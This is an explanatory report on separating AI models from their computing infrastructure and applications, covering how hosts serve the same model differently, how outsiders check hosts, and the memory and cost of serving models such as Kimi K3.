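# Separating AI models from computing infrastructure and applications, and who can run frontier systems

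## The three layers and what separating them means

A frontier AI system, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, consists of a trained model, the computing infrastructure that runs the model, and the applications through which people use it. These look like a single product to a chatbot user, and one company sometimes supplies nearly all of it, but often several do. How easily the parts can be separated does much to determine whether only the few companies that train the models can run such a system, or whether a cloud company or government that has not trained one can too.

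A model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer chooses the function's general form, called the architecture, and then trains it on many chips, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the function's outputs fit the training data. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files and knows the architecture has the model. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it happens every time someone makes a request, whereas training happens more or less once per version. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run within the terms of a licence. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through their own service or a partner's.

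Organisations fall into roughly the same three layers. The model layer consists of the trained models and the organisations that develop them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The infrastructure layer consists of the chips, data centres, power and cloud services that models train and run on. Its best-known members are the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own very large fleets of data centres. The application layer consists of the products and tools through which people and organisations use a model. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition, uses the same three layers but finds that Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, work as coalitions across two of them, while Google covers both by itself.

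### One request, from the screen to the chips and back

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The programmer types into an application, which passes the text to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. The harness assembles a prompt much longer than what the programmer typed. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools (such as a command shell), a note on which folders the agent may change, the programmer's standing preferences, the current folder and, last, the request. All this happens on the programmer's own machine.

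The harness then sends the bundle to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model and receives its answers. OpenAI normally runs the API that Codex calls, but users can change the address, and Codex will work with any host that implements the same interface. A second interface connects the screen to the harness. AI Engineer (2026), a conference page on a talk about Codex, points out that this interface lets other companies build their own front end on OpenAI's open-source harness.

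The serving software runs behind the API. Closed developers keep theirs private, but it has to do much the same jobs as vLLM, an open-source program. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a server process that converts text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), a scheduler that picks which waiting requests to process next, and one worker process for each GPU, the type of chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. Each worker loads its share of the weights. The documentation's example is a model with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes. Each GPU in the example holds at most 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them hold about 50 gigabytes each and compute every answer together.

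The model produces tokens one after another, and the server turns them back into text and streams it to the harness. The text may not be the final answer. In Bolin's example, the model first outputs a request to run a command that reads the README file. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This loop can repeat many times before a final message appears on the screen, up to the limit of the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation instead of starting again, which would be very slow. If the user switches to a different model mid-conversation, the server can't reuse that computation.

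In this case OpenAI supplies the application, the harness, the model and the API, while other companies supply the hardware. Narechania's *The AI Technology Stack* names Nvidia as the leading designer of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan as the company that fabricates them and ASML as a supplier of the specialised tools. If the model is open-weight, a company other than its developer can also run it. In *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)*, Yucesoy and Li (2025) describe how their employer, Ubicloud, works as an inference provider, a company that hosts models and sells access to them. Ubicloud answers customers' requests using Meta's Llama 4, without Meta's involvement. It loads the model's weights into several copies of vLLM, spreads the requests across them, checks that the copies are healthy and handles upgrades.

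### Three tests of separability

Separability is the extent to which a different organisation can supply, run or replace one layer without loss in the others. It can differ between pairs of layers, since a model might be easy to separate from its chips but hard to separate from its application. It also depends on what counts as a loss, so it helps to have three tests.

The technical test of separation is to swap one layer, leave the others unchanged, and measure how much worse quality, speed or cost becomes. Ordinary computing routinely passes this test. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that each layer depends only on the interface of the layer below, not its inner workings, so a program written for one family of processors runs on both Intel's and AMD's versions. The paper argues that AI lacks interfaces this settled,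 and that integrated companies will keep their advantage until it has them. This argument draws on the history of the personal computer rather than on measurement, but it identifies interfaces as the thing to examine. The paper also describes an extreme case of a model and hardware that can't be separated, a chip from the company Taalas with the weights of a small Llama model permanently built into its memory. The chip is extremely fast but can't run any other model.

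Anthropic's Claude models sit near the other end. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company serves them on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and holds all three to strict standards of equivalence. In August and September 2025, however, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. One of them sent short requests to servers configured for very long ones. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, while the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. For some weeks, then, the quality of nominally the same model depended on the host. Claude seems to pass the technical test as long as someone keeps working to make it perform equally well across hosts.

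The operational test is whether an organisation other than the developer can run the model. Amazon sells Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud arm AWS operates the service, and customers' data stay inside AWS's boundary. On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in and pay through Amazon, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside that boundary. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* and Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* both describe this division. The price per token is the same, but new features reach the Anthropic-run service on the day of release and Bedrock later. The 2025 postmortem reports that Anthropic's engineers wrote the fix for the routing bug, and that its rollout reached Bedrock two days after the other platforms. So Amazon does run Claude, but it seems to depend on Anthropic for at least part of the software and for repairs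 to it.

The legal or economic test concerns owners and contracts: do the layers belong to different organisations, and is each free to deal with others or to leave? Formal ownership is the easy half. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* lists what can hold a customer in place even where no contract forbids leaving, including prompts written for one model, evaluations tuned to its behaviour, and security certifications built around one supplier. (Part of the draft's larger argument rests on a plateau in model capabilities, which has not arrived. The list doesn't need it.)

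### Where the tests disagree

Claude on Bedrock is a closed model on a rival's cloud, since Amazon also develops models. It passes the technical test and, with the reservations above, the operational one. The separation of ownership is less clear. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would spend heavily on AWS technology for ten years, train and run Claude on Amazon's chips, and take further investment from Amazon. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's host, chip supplier, part-owner and competitor. The two companies are not independent, although Google's and Microsoft's clouds also offer Claude.

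Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic would take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to SpaceX, while SpaceX's own AI laboratory, xAI, carried on in Colossus 2. The model and the data centre therefore belong to companies that openly compete with each other. But SpaceX supplies capacity much as a landlord would, and the deal is not evidence that it could run Claude.

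Kimi K3 reverses the pattern. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights on 27 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, so anyone who accepts the licence can hold the model. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. At roughly four bits per weight, the files take up at least 1.4 terabytes and would need eighteen 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them, before any working memory. Northflank, a company that sells help with such deployments, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for production use and has published no minimum. A smaller cluster can presumably serve a few users, but most organisations that pass the legal test would fail the operational one, because they could not run Kimi K3 at any useful scale.

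Legal ties can also undo a separation that otherwise works. In June 2026 AWS put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. Three days later, citing a US government export control directive, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users of that model and the related Mythos 5, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) recounts, though AWS was still technically able to run both.

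### Operating, securing and adapting

An organisation's operating capacity consists of its ability to operate, secure and adapt a model. Operating means keeping the model running reliably, which takes chips, serving software and staff who notice when the output gets worse. Securing means protecting the weights from theft, users' data from exposure and third parties from misuse of the model. Adapting means changing the system to suit a need. This can be as simple as rewriting the harness's instructions or adding tools, or as involved as fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on chosen data or tasks.

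An organization can have one of these abilities without the others because each depends on different things. Operating a model depends mostly on hardware and engineers, securing it on who controls the files and can see the traffic, and deeply adapting it on having the weights and permission to alter them. A company that buys access through an API can adapt its own harness freely without operating the model. A developer can have all the knowledge and still lack the machines. For example, Axios describes the Colossus deal as an answer to a severe shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic, whose customers had been running into usage limits.

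Fable 5 is the clearest case of operating a model without securing it, because AWS ran the model while Anthropic monitored it for misuse. InfoQ explains that with earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and outputs stayed with AWS and the model's developer never saw them. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required customers to share both with it for 30 days, with human review, saying it needed them to catch new attacks and ways around its safeguards. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that this removed the whole reason for using Bedrock, which was its neutral position between customers and developers. His objection is strong for a hospital whose data agreement covers only AWS, but it doesn't really answer Anthropic's point that a developer cannot look for misuse in traffic it never sees.

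Open weights shift the difficulty from the user to the developer. A hospital that ran Kimi K3 on its own machines could keep every patient record in the building and, if the licence allowed, fine-tune the model. But nobody can protect weights that are already public, and the developer cannot monitor how others use them.

### More layers, or a network

Using three layers is a choice, and others use more. Narechania uses four, with chips separate from cloud services. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* covers a January 2026 appearance at Davos in which Jensen Huang, its chief executive, described a "five-layer cake". *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for governing AI as a commons, lists his layers from the bottom up as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Both schemes mostly subdivide the infrastructure layer. This is useful for working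 out why a host is short of computing capacity, since shortages of electricity and chips have different remedies and suppliers.

The six layers of Lin and colleagues are harder to match to these three. Their bottom layer holds both the hardware and the model, which they treat as a kind of processor. Above it are serving, context, tools, orchestration and applications. This scheme may well be better for engineers building agents, but it hides the boundary between model and hardware, which matters most for asking who can take a model elsewhere. It also shows that serving software is hard to place in the three-layer scheme. vLLM, for example, belongs to no cloud company or model developer, and either may run it. It counts as infrastructure here because its job is to run models, but the 2025 bugs arose in this part of the system, and a user could not have told whether the model or the infrastructure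 was at fault.

A stack, however many layers it has, implies that dependence runs one way, from the top down. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a graph in which each point is an organisation, and the ties between them come from a dataset built from public documents. An arrow runs from an organisation that provides something, such as chips, models or money, to the one that receives it, and partners or competitors are linked in both directions. One organisation can play several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Arrows can also form a closed loop, and Cen and colleagues note that there is no clear upstream or downstream within one.

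The relationship between Amazon and Anthropic is circular. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing to train its model, and Amazon sells the resulting model on Bedrock. A stack diagram would show only that Amazon sits underneath Anthropic. That is accurate enough for the technical test, which is about which software or hardware calls on which. For the test of ownership and contract, the graph is better because it shows the investment and the competition as well as the chips.

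## Running the same model on different chips and hosts

The developer of an open-weight model normally publishes the weights with a description of the architecture, a tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and a chat template, a short program that lays out a conversation in the format the model saw in training. The host supplies the rest: code for its own chips, a number format for the arithmetic, rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, and a parser that detects requests to use a tool in the model's output. Two hosts with identical weights can therefore give different answers.

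### What can go wrong between the weights and the answer

A chip runs a model as a long series of kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel written for one family of chips generally won't run on another. Two correct kernels can also give slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c doesn't always equal a + (b + c). This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces, and everything after that token may change as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-weight model and got 80 different answers, even though every run used the same software and always took the most probable token.

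The number format matters more. Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory and time at some risk to quality. A host may quantize a model to fit it onto fewer chips, and may not tell its customers. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On average, the six 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower than the thirteen 16-bit versions on a set of mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. There was no gap on simple general-knowledge tests. The paper gives the largest AIME difference between hosts as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

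At very low precision a model can stop working. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 model files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, and all seven were low-bit versions of models with four billion weights or fewer. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical numbers each time, so the files weren't corrupt. One of the models failed at four precisions. At three of them, a calibration step, which uses sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most, raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. These models are tiny, and large ones probably tolerate low precision better, but a correct conversion doesn't guarantee a working model.

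Prompt formatting and sampling settings can also change a model's results substantially. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on the same kind of Nvidia chip, in the same 16-bit format, under five serving programs and a reference implementation. In the worst case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on grade-school arithmetic problems under the reference implementation and 61.9% under Ollama. Two hidden defaults in Ollama explained the gap. Ollama put an extra beginning-of-text marker in front of each prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once the model has used them. This presumably hurts a model that has to repeat the same figures while it works through a calculation, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

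After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences due to rounding. When they stopped the serving program from reusing computation between prompts that begin alike, the same model's score on 198 science questions rose by 3.5 points (seven questions) under Ollama and fell by half a point (one question) under another program, llama.cpp. No single optimisation consistently helped or hurt. The serving program also changed the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) by up to 8.9 points, so a developer's safety tests don't fully apply when someone else hosts the model. The models tested had at most 30 billion weights and most tests handled one request at a time, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to a frontier model on a busy cluster.

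### Repairing Kimi K2's tool calls

Agents depend on tool calls, which in turn depend on the template and parser matching the model's format exactly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make Moonshot's Kimi K2 work as well on vLLM as on Moonshot's own API. In a standard set of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's API, all valid, but only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

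The engineer found three faults. The first involved an option in Kimi's template that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes on only the options a template declares, and Kimi's template accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM therefore dropped the option without warning, and the model continued in plain text instead of beginning a structured reply. The second fault arose when an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, and the template, which expected text, printed the list's code into the prompt.

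The third concerned the identifiers that Kimi K2 gives its tool calls. If the conversation contained identifiers in another system's style, the model sometimes copied that style, and vLLM's parser then failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before passing the conversation to the model, but that step does not come with the weights.

After Moonshot corrected the template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 (the post gives 971 in another place). Most of the remaining failures seem to have been calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from producing the name of any tool not on the list, and vLLM had nothing equivalent at the time. So some of the quality that customers see in Kimi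 K2 comes from Moonshot's private serving code.

### How much hosts differ in practice

Moonshot AI published its test because performance varied between hosts and it was hard for customers to check, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. As described by EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes a version of the test, the verifier replays a fixed set of conversations to a host, records whether the model calls a tool or stops, and compares these decisions with those of Moonshot's own API. The main score, F1, combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of the API's calls that the host also made. A separate check tests whether each call has the right format.

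Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference in Moonshot's 2025 results. The repaired vLLM installation had an F1 of 83.6%. However, Moonshot's reference is its own commercial service, which includes extras such as the Enforcer. A low score therefore means that a host differs from Moonshot's product, not necessarily that it has tampered with the model.

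Moonshot replaced the verifier with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company had traced many of the odd scores that users reported to incorrect sampling settings. Its API now requires a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). The new verifier first checks that a host enforces such settings, then tests how it handles images, tool calls and mathematics. Moonshot included the mathematics test because long answers reveal quantization and memory faults that don't show up in short ones. The full evaluation took Moonshot about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is practical for a host but inconvenient for most customers.

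Some of these differences can disappear quickly. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b by running the 2025 AIME 32 times on each, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores. Six hosts reached 93.3%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Within days, Azure and Groq were both at 93.3%. Amazon had slipped to 80.0%, and Google's cloud, new to the chart, scored 83.3%. Being a hyperscaler evidently didn't help much, since specialised hosts with far smaller fleets did better.

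Hosts of the same model can differ in speed, prompt limits, interfaces and error reporting as well as accuracy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using logs and probes from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts. Most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed varied much more, and choosing a host for each request raised the average output speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over the official service. Some hosts had lower limits on prompt length, which rules them out for tasks that need a long document. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported each tested model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one. A few hosts returned a success code and an empty reply when a request failed, which makes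 it hard for an application to detect that it should retry.

Several of the study's authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers think that hosts differ and that choosing between them requires a router. Others can check the finding about interfaces fairly easily. The study doesn't claim that the hosts were running identical weights, and its measurements couldn't have established that.

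### Checking a host from outside

Customers can't inspect a host's machines, so a black-box test has to rely on the host's answers alone, comparing them with those of a trusted copy of the model. Requiring an exact match would fail honest hosts because of rounding differences, so the tester has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues make the comparison one token at a time. The verifier feeds the host's finished answer through its own copy of the model and looks at what that copy would have chosen at each position. Sampling normally involves random noise, but if both sides start from the same random seed, the noise is the same too. The score for a token $t$ is

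$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the trusted copy's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the shared noise. If the copy would have chosen the same token, δ is zero. It is small for a near-tie and large for a token that the copy would hardly ever have picked. In controlled tests over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the evidence comes from averaging over many of them, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.

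At a temperature of zero, sampling is no longer random, so anyone with the weights can test a public host without its cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this way in November 2025. They sent each host 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran the model themselves in 16 bits and in three quantized configurations. Groq was close to the 16-bit version and SiliconFlow to the 8-bit version, as each had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The score alone doesn't show whether a host is using a cheaper model or an outdated template.

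The same problem affects a larger recent audit from a Tencent laboratory. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent each host 12 prompts with one-token answers, 50 times each, and compared the frequencies of the answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official API. Their measure, a form of KL divergence, is about zero when the two distributions agree. The official API scored −0.0007 when tested against itself. All six outside hosts differed significantly, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. DeepInfra, which labels its version as 8-bit, had the lowest score of the six.

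These differences are a weak guide to usefulness. Wu and colleagues found little relation between a host's divergence and its accuracy on hard science questions. DigitalOcean, the host with the most erratic output over long texts, succeeded on 82.6% of command-line tasks in the quarter with the least model output and 13.6% in the quarter with the most. Erratic output may explain that drop, but this is a guess, because long tasks are harder on any host and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison host didn't grow steadily with length.

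A dishonest host is a worse problem because it can read every prompt. If it recognises a test, it can send that request to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the test questions secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Black-box tests are good at catching mistakes and undisclosed cost-cutting by hosts that aren't trying to evade them. They also need a reference that the tester has reason to trust.

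### Closed models on several kinds of chip

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can't produce a reference for checking hosts. A customer could compare Claude on Amazon's service with Claude on Anthropic's own, but would miss a fault common to both. The developer and its hosts therefore have to do the checking.

The bugs of August and September 2025 show how hard that can be. Besides the routing error, Anthropic describes two faults that affected Claude on Google's TPU chips. The first was a wrong setting that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. It affected Anthropic's own API for up to nine days, but not the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

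The other problem arose when the chips that share Claude's weights had to agree on the most probable token. Claude's code did this calculation in 16 bits, but Google's compiler, which translates the code into TPU instructions, moved some steps to 32 bits because the hardware handles those faster. The steps could then produce different results, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. For some batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method while it worked with Google's compiler team on a repair.

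Anthropic's regular evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic had the weights, the source code and the chipmaker's help, but it still needed weeks and repeated user complaints to find the faults. A host with less access would presumably have taken longer.

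### Models designed with the hardware in mind

Even without bugs, a model can run more slowly on a different host, because developers increasingly design a model's architecture together with the kernels that run it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a complicated architecture in which most layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to produce each token, because its engineers combined operations. Using fewer, larger kernels keeps a chip busy and reduces the time spent starting them. A host whose chips can't run those kernels has to write its own or break the work into many small steps.

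*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) illustrates the drawbacks of the second option in its account of further training DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, but one operation in the models' new attention mechanism took 17% of the time while using less than a tenth of the chips' computing capability. Other new features ran as large numbers of tiny kernels that mostly moved data. These measurements are of training, which differs from inference. The paper also describes many of the small kernels as candidates for merging, so some of the inefficiency reflects optimization that nobody had done yet.

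The number format is harder to work around. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format called FP4. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on older AMD chips, which have no circuits for FP4 arithmetic. Software can't add those circuits, so custom kernels have to unpack the weights into another format while the model runs. This unpacking is one of the main sources of overhead, along with sorting and synchronising the work.

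Chipmakers are also developing their own 4-bit formats. Nvidia's is NVFP4, and the company's *Kimi-K2.6* deployment guide uses a copy of Moonshot's model converted to that format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) presents a format suited to Huawei's chips, whose basic unit handles 64 numbers at once. HiFloat4 groups numbers in blocks of 64, while NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and so needs four groups for the same job. The paper does not itself measure speed or power. It also reports that MXFP4, a format not tied to Huawei, suits the Ascend chips well, which weakens the idea that each chip family needs its own format.

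DeepSeek-V4 is probably the best evidence that a large model can move between rival families of chips. Nvidia and Huawei both announced instructions for serving it on their chips from the day of release. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and Huawei had collaborated closely before the launch. TrendForce, a market research firm, counted several Chinese chipmakers that supported the model on the first day, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically come months later. These accounts come mostly from the chipmakers, and speeds can vary widely among chips that support the model. DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when new Huawei chips were due.

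Early access seems to explain much of this. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how its engineers prepared for Kimi K3's new attention design and 4-bit weights before Moonshot AI published them. vLLM's instructions for the model list three Nvidia systems and one AMD system as verified. A chipmaker or host without early access starts later and may still face uneven software afterwards. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) notes that the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate codebase that rewrites large parts of the original and, depending on the version, offers only some of its features.

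### Which losses are repairable

Ordinary engineering faults caused most of the dramatic losses of quality. A missing marker, an ignored setting or a compiler bug can ruin a model's answers, but once somebody finds the cause, it is usually easy to fix and the quality returns. Finding the cause is harder, and the people who managed it generally had help from the model's developer. Rounding differences are harder to remove, because hosts would have to give up optimisations they need for speed. But at the scales that Pape and colleagues tested, these differences raised scores about as often as they lowered them, so it would be odd to count them as a loss of quality.

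Quantization is a deliberate choice, and a host with enough memory can undo it by going back to the developer's original format. Otherwise, the host has to accept whatever accuracy it loses.

The remaining problem is the mismatch between a model's design and a host's chips, which mainly makes the model slower and more expensive to run. The AMD chips can unpack FP4 weights and still compute the right answer. Anthropic could replace a fast but faulty method with an exact one that was only slightly less efficient. Better kernels can recover part of such a loss, but engineers have to repeat the work for each new architecture, and the rest of the loss lasts until the host buys different chips. A host running a frontier model on chips that don't suit its design should therefore expect to match the original's answers eventually, but to pay more for each one. There is still little direct evidence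 for this, because the most careful comparisons of quality used small models or a single family of chips.

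## What it takes to serve a frontier-size model

A host with the right chips and working kernels still needs enough memory to hold a very large model and enough customers to pay for it. Published figures allow a reasonable estimate of both.

### Fitting the weights

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of weights times the bytes used for each, so one trillion weights at one byte each take up about 1 terabyte. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, or 141 per chip, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer. The weights fit, but a common setting limits the serving software to 90% of the memory, which leaves about 15 gigabytes for everything else. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 has one trillion one-byte weights, and its official deployment guide, which Wu and colleagues cite, gives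 16 H200s as the smallest unit for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens.

Quantization reduces the hardware needed to run each copy of a model. The 4-bit files of the later Kimi K2.6 take up 594 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s as the minimum for another 4-bit version, with conversations twice as long. NVIDIA runs each copy of K2.6 on four of its newer B200s.

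Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of each layer consists of separate sub-networks called experts and only a few of them process any given token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 92 such layers, with 896 experts each, of which 16 process a token. An expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, so together the experts hold

$$92 \times 896 \times 3 \times 3584 \times 3072 \approx 2.72 \text{ trillion weights}$$

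out of the model's 2.8 trillion. K3 stores these in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight and 1.45 terabytes in all. The other parts, including the attention layers, are not in the 4-bit format and take up most of the rest of the files, which total about 1.56 terabytes according to AMD (2026).

Umans AI, a small hosting company, points out in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for the weights alone. vLLM therefore gives a minimum of 16 B200s or eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each.

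### Memory for the conversation

To produce a token, a model's attention layers look back at all the earlier ones. The server saves the intermediate results for those tokens, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache, and with ordinary attention its size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times T$$

where *L* is the number of attention layers, *H* the number of key-value heads in each, *d* the number of values per head, *b* the bytes per value and *T* the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. If all 93 of K3's layers worked this way, with its 96 heads of 128 values, a conversation of a million tokens would need 2.4 terabytes at one byte per value, more than the model itself. (Many models share keys and values between heads, so few would be quite this bad.)

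K3 needs far less memory. Only 24 of its layers store a record of every token. Each layer compresses each token's record to 576 values, so the records for a million-token conversation take up about 14.5 gigabytes. The other 69 layers each store a running summary that doesn't grow with the conversation. At four bytes per value, these summaries take up about 0.4 gigabytes per conversation.

Memory is still short on the smallest unit, which has eight B300s. Each chip holds about 195 gigabytes of weights, which leaves at most 93 gigabytes free. Tensor parallelism, the simplest way to split the model, divides each matrix among the chips but normally gives every chip its own copy of the compressed cache. At two bytes per value, 93 gigabytes can hold 3.4 million tokens. SemiAnalysis puts the actual figure at 3.25 million, but the close match may be partly luck, since the server needs some memory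 for other purposes.

SemiAnalysis tested K3 by replaying recorded sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Throughput on eight B300s stopped rising at about eight concurrent sessions. The cache should have held about 22 prompts of median length, so much longer sessions and saved copies of the running summaries presumably took up a lot of the space. Once the cache overflowed, the server could reuse less than 10% of its earlier work, against a theoretical 95%, and had to process most of each long prompt again. vLLM also disables this reuse by default for K3, so unless the operator turns it on, the server reprocesses the whole prompt on every turn.

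### Why tokens get cheaper with more users

When a chip produces one token for one user, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating. If several users are waiting, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This is called batching, and it is the main reason large services are cheaper per token.

A mixture-of-experts model needs an especially large batch. Suppose eight users each need a token from K3 and the model picks experts independently and evenly. Their 128 choices in a layer fall on about 120 different experts, so most of the experts that the chips fetch serve only one token. With 512 users, the 8,192 choices cover all 896 experts, and each serves about nine tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), an account of running K2 on 128 H200s, gives the same reason for using large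 batches.

Large batches need more cache, and hosts make room for it by spreading the model's experts across many chips. With eight chips, each has to hold 112 experts per layer, or about 181 gigabytes over the whole model. With 64 chips, each holds 14 per layer, or 23 gigabytes, and each conversation's cache can sit on one chip instead of eight. But the chips have to exchange tokens at every layer, which requires a very fast network, and some chips have to wait for those with popular experts to finish. For these reasons, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them, although eight can hold the model.

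Large hosts often also use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses. Reading keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while writing depends more on the speed of its memory. One layout that vLLM tested uses eight chips for reading and 16 for writing.

The hardware cost of a million tokens is

$$\frac{10^6 \times p}{3600 \times r \times u}$$

where *p* is the hourly price of a chip, *r* the tokens per second it produces when busy and *u* the share of the time it is busy. On eight chips, vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user, or about 14 per chip. In its high-throughput tests it got more than 2,000 per chip. At $9.50 per chip-hour, that is the difference between $190 and $1.32 per million tokens. The gap is only approximate, because the higher figure may count tokens read as well as written, and vLLM measured it on a rack-scale system that may rent at another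 price. A service that is idle half the time pays twice as much per token in either case.

Speculative decoding helps a host with few users. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks all the predictions in one pass. In vLLM's tests, this raised the single-user speed to 331 tokens per second, which lowers the cost to about $64 per million output tokens, compared with the $15 that Moonshot's API charges for K3.

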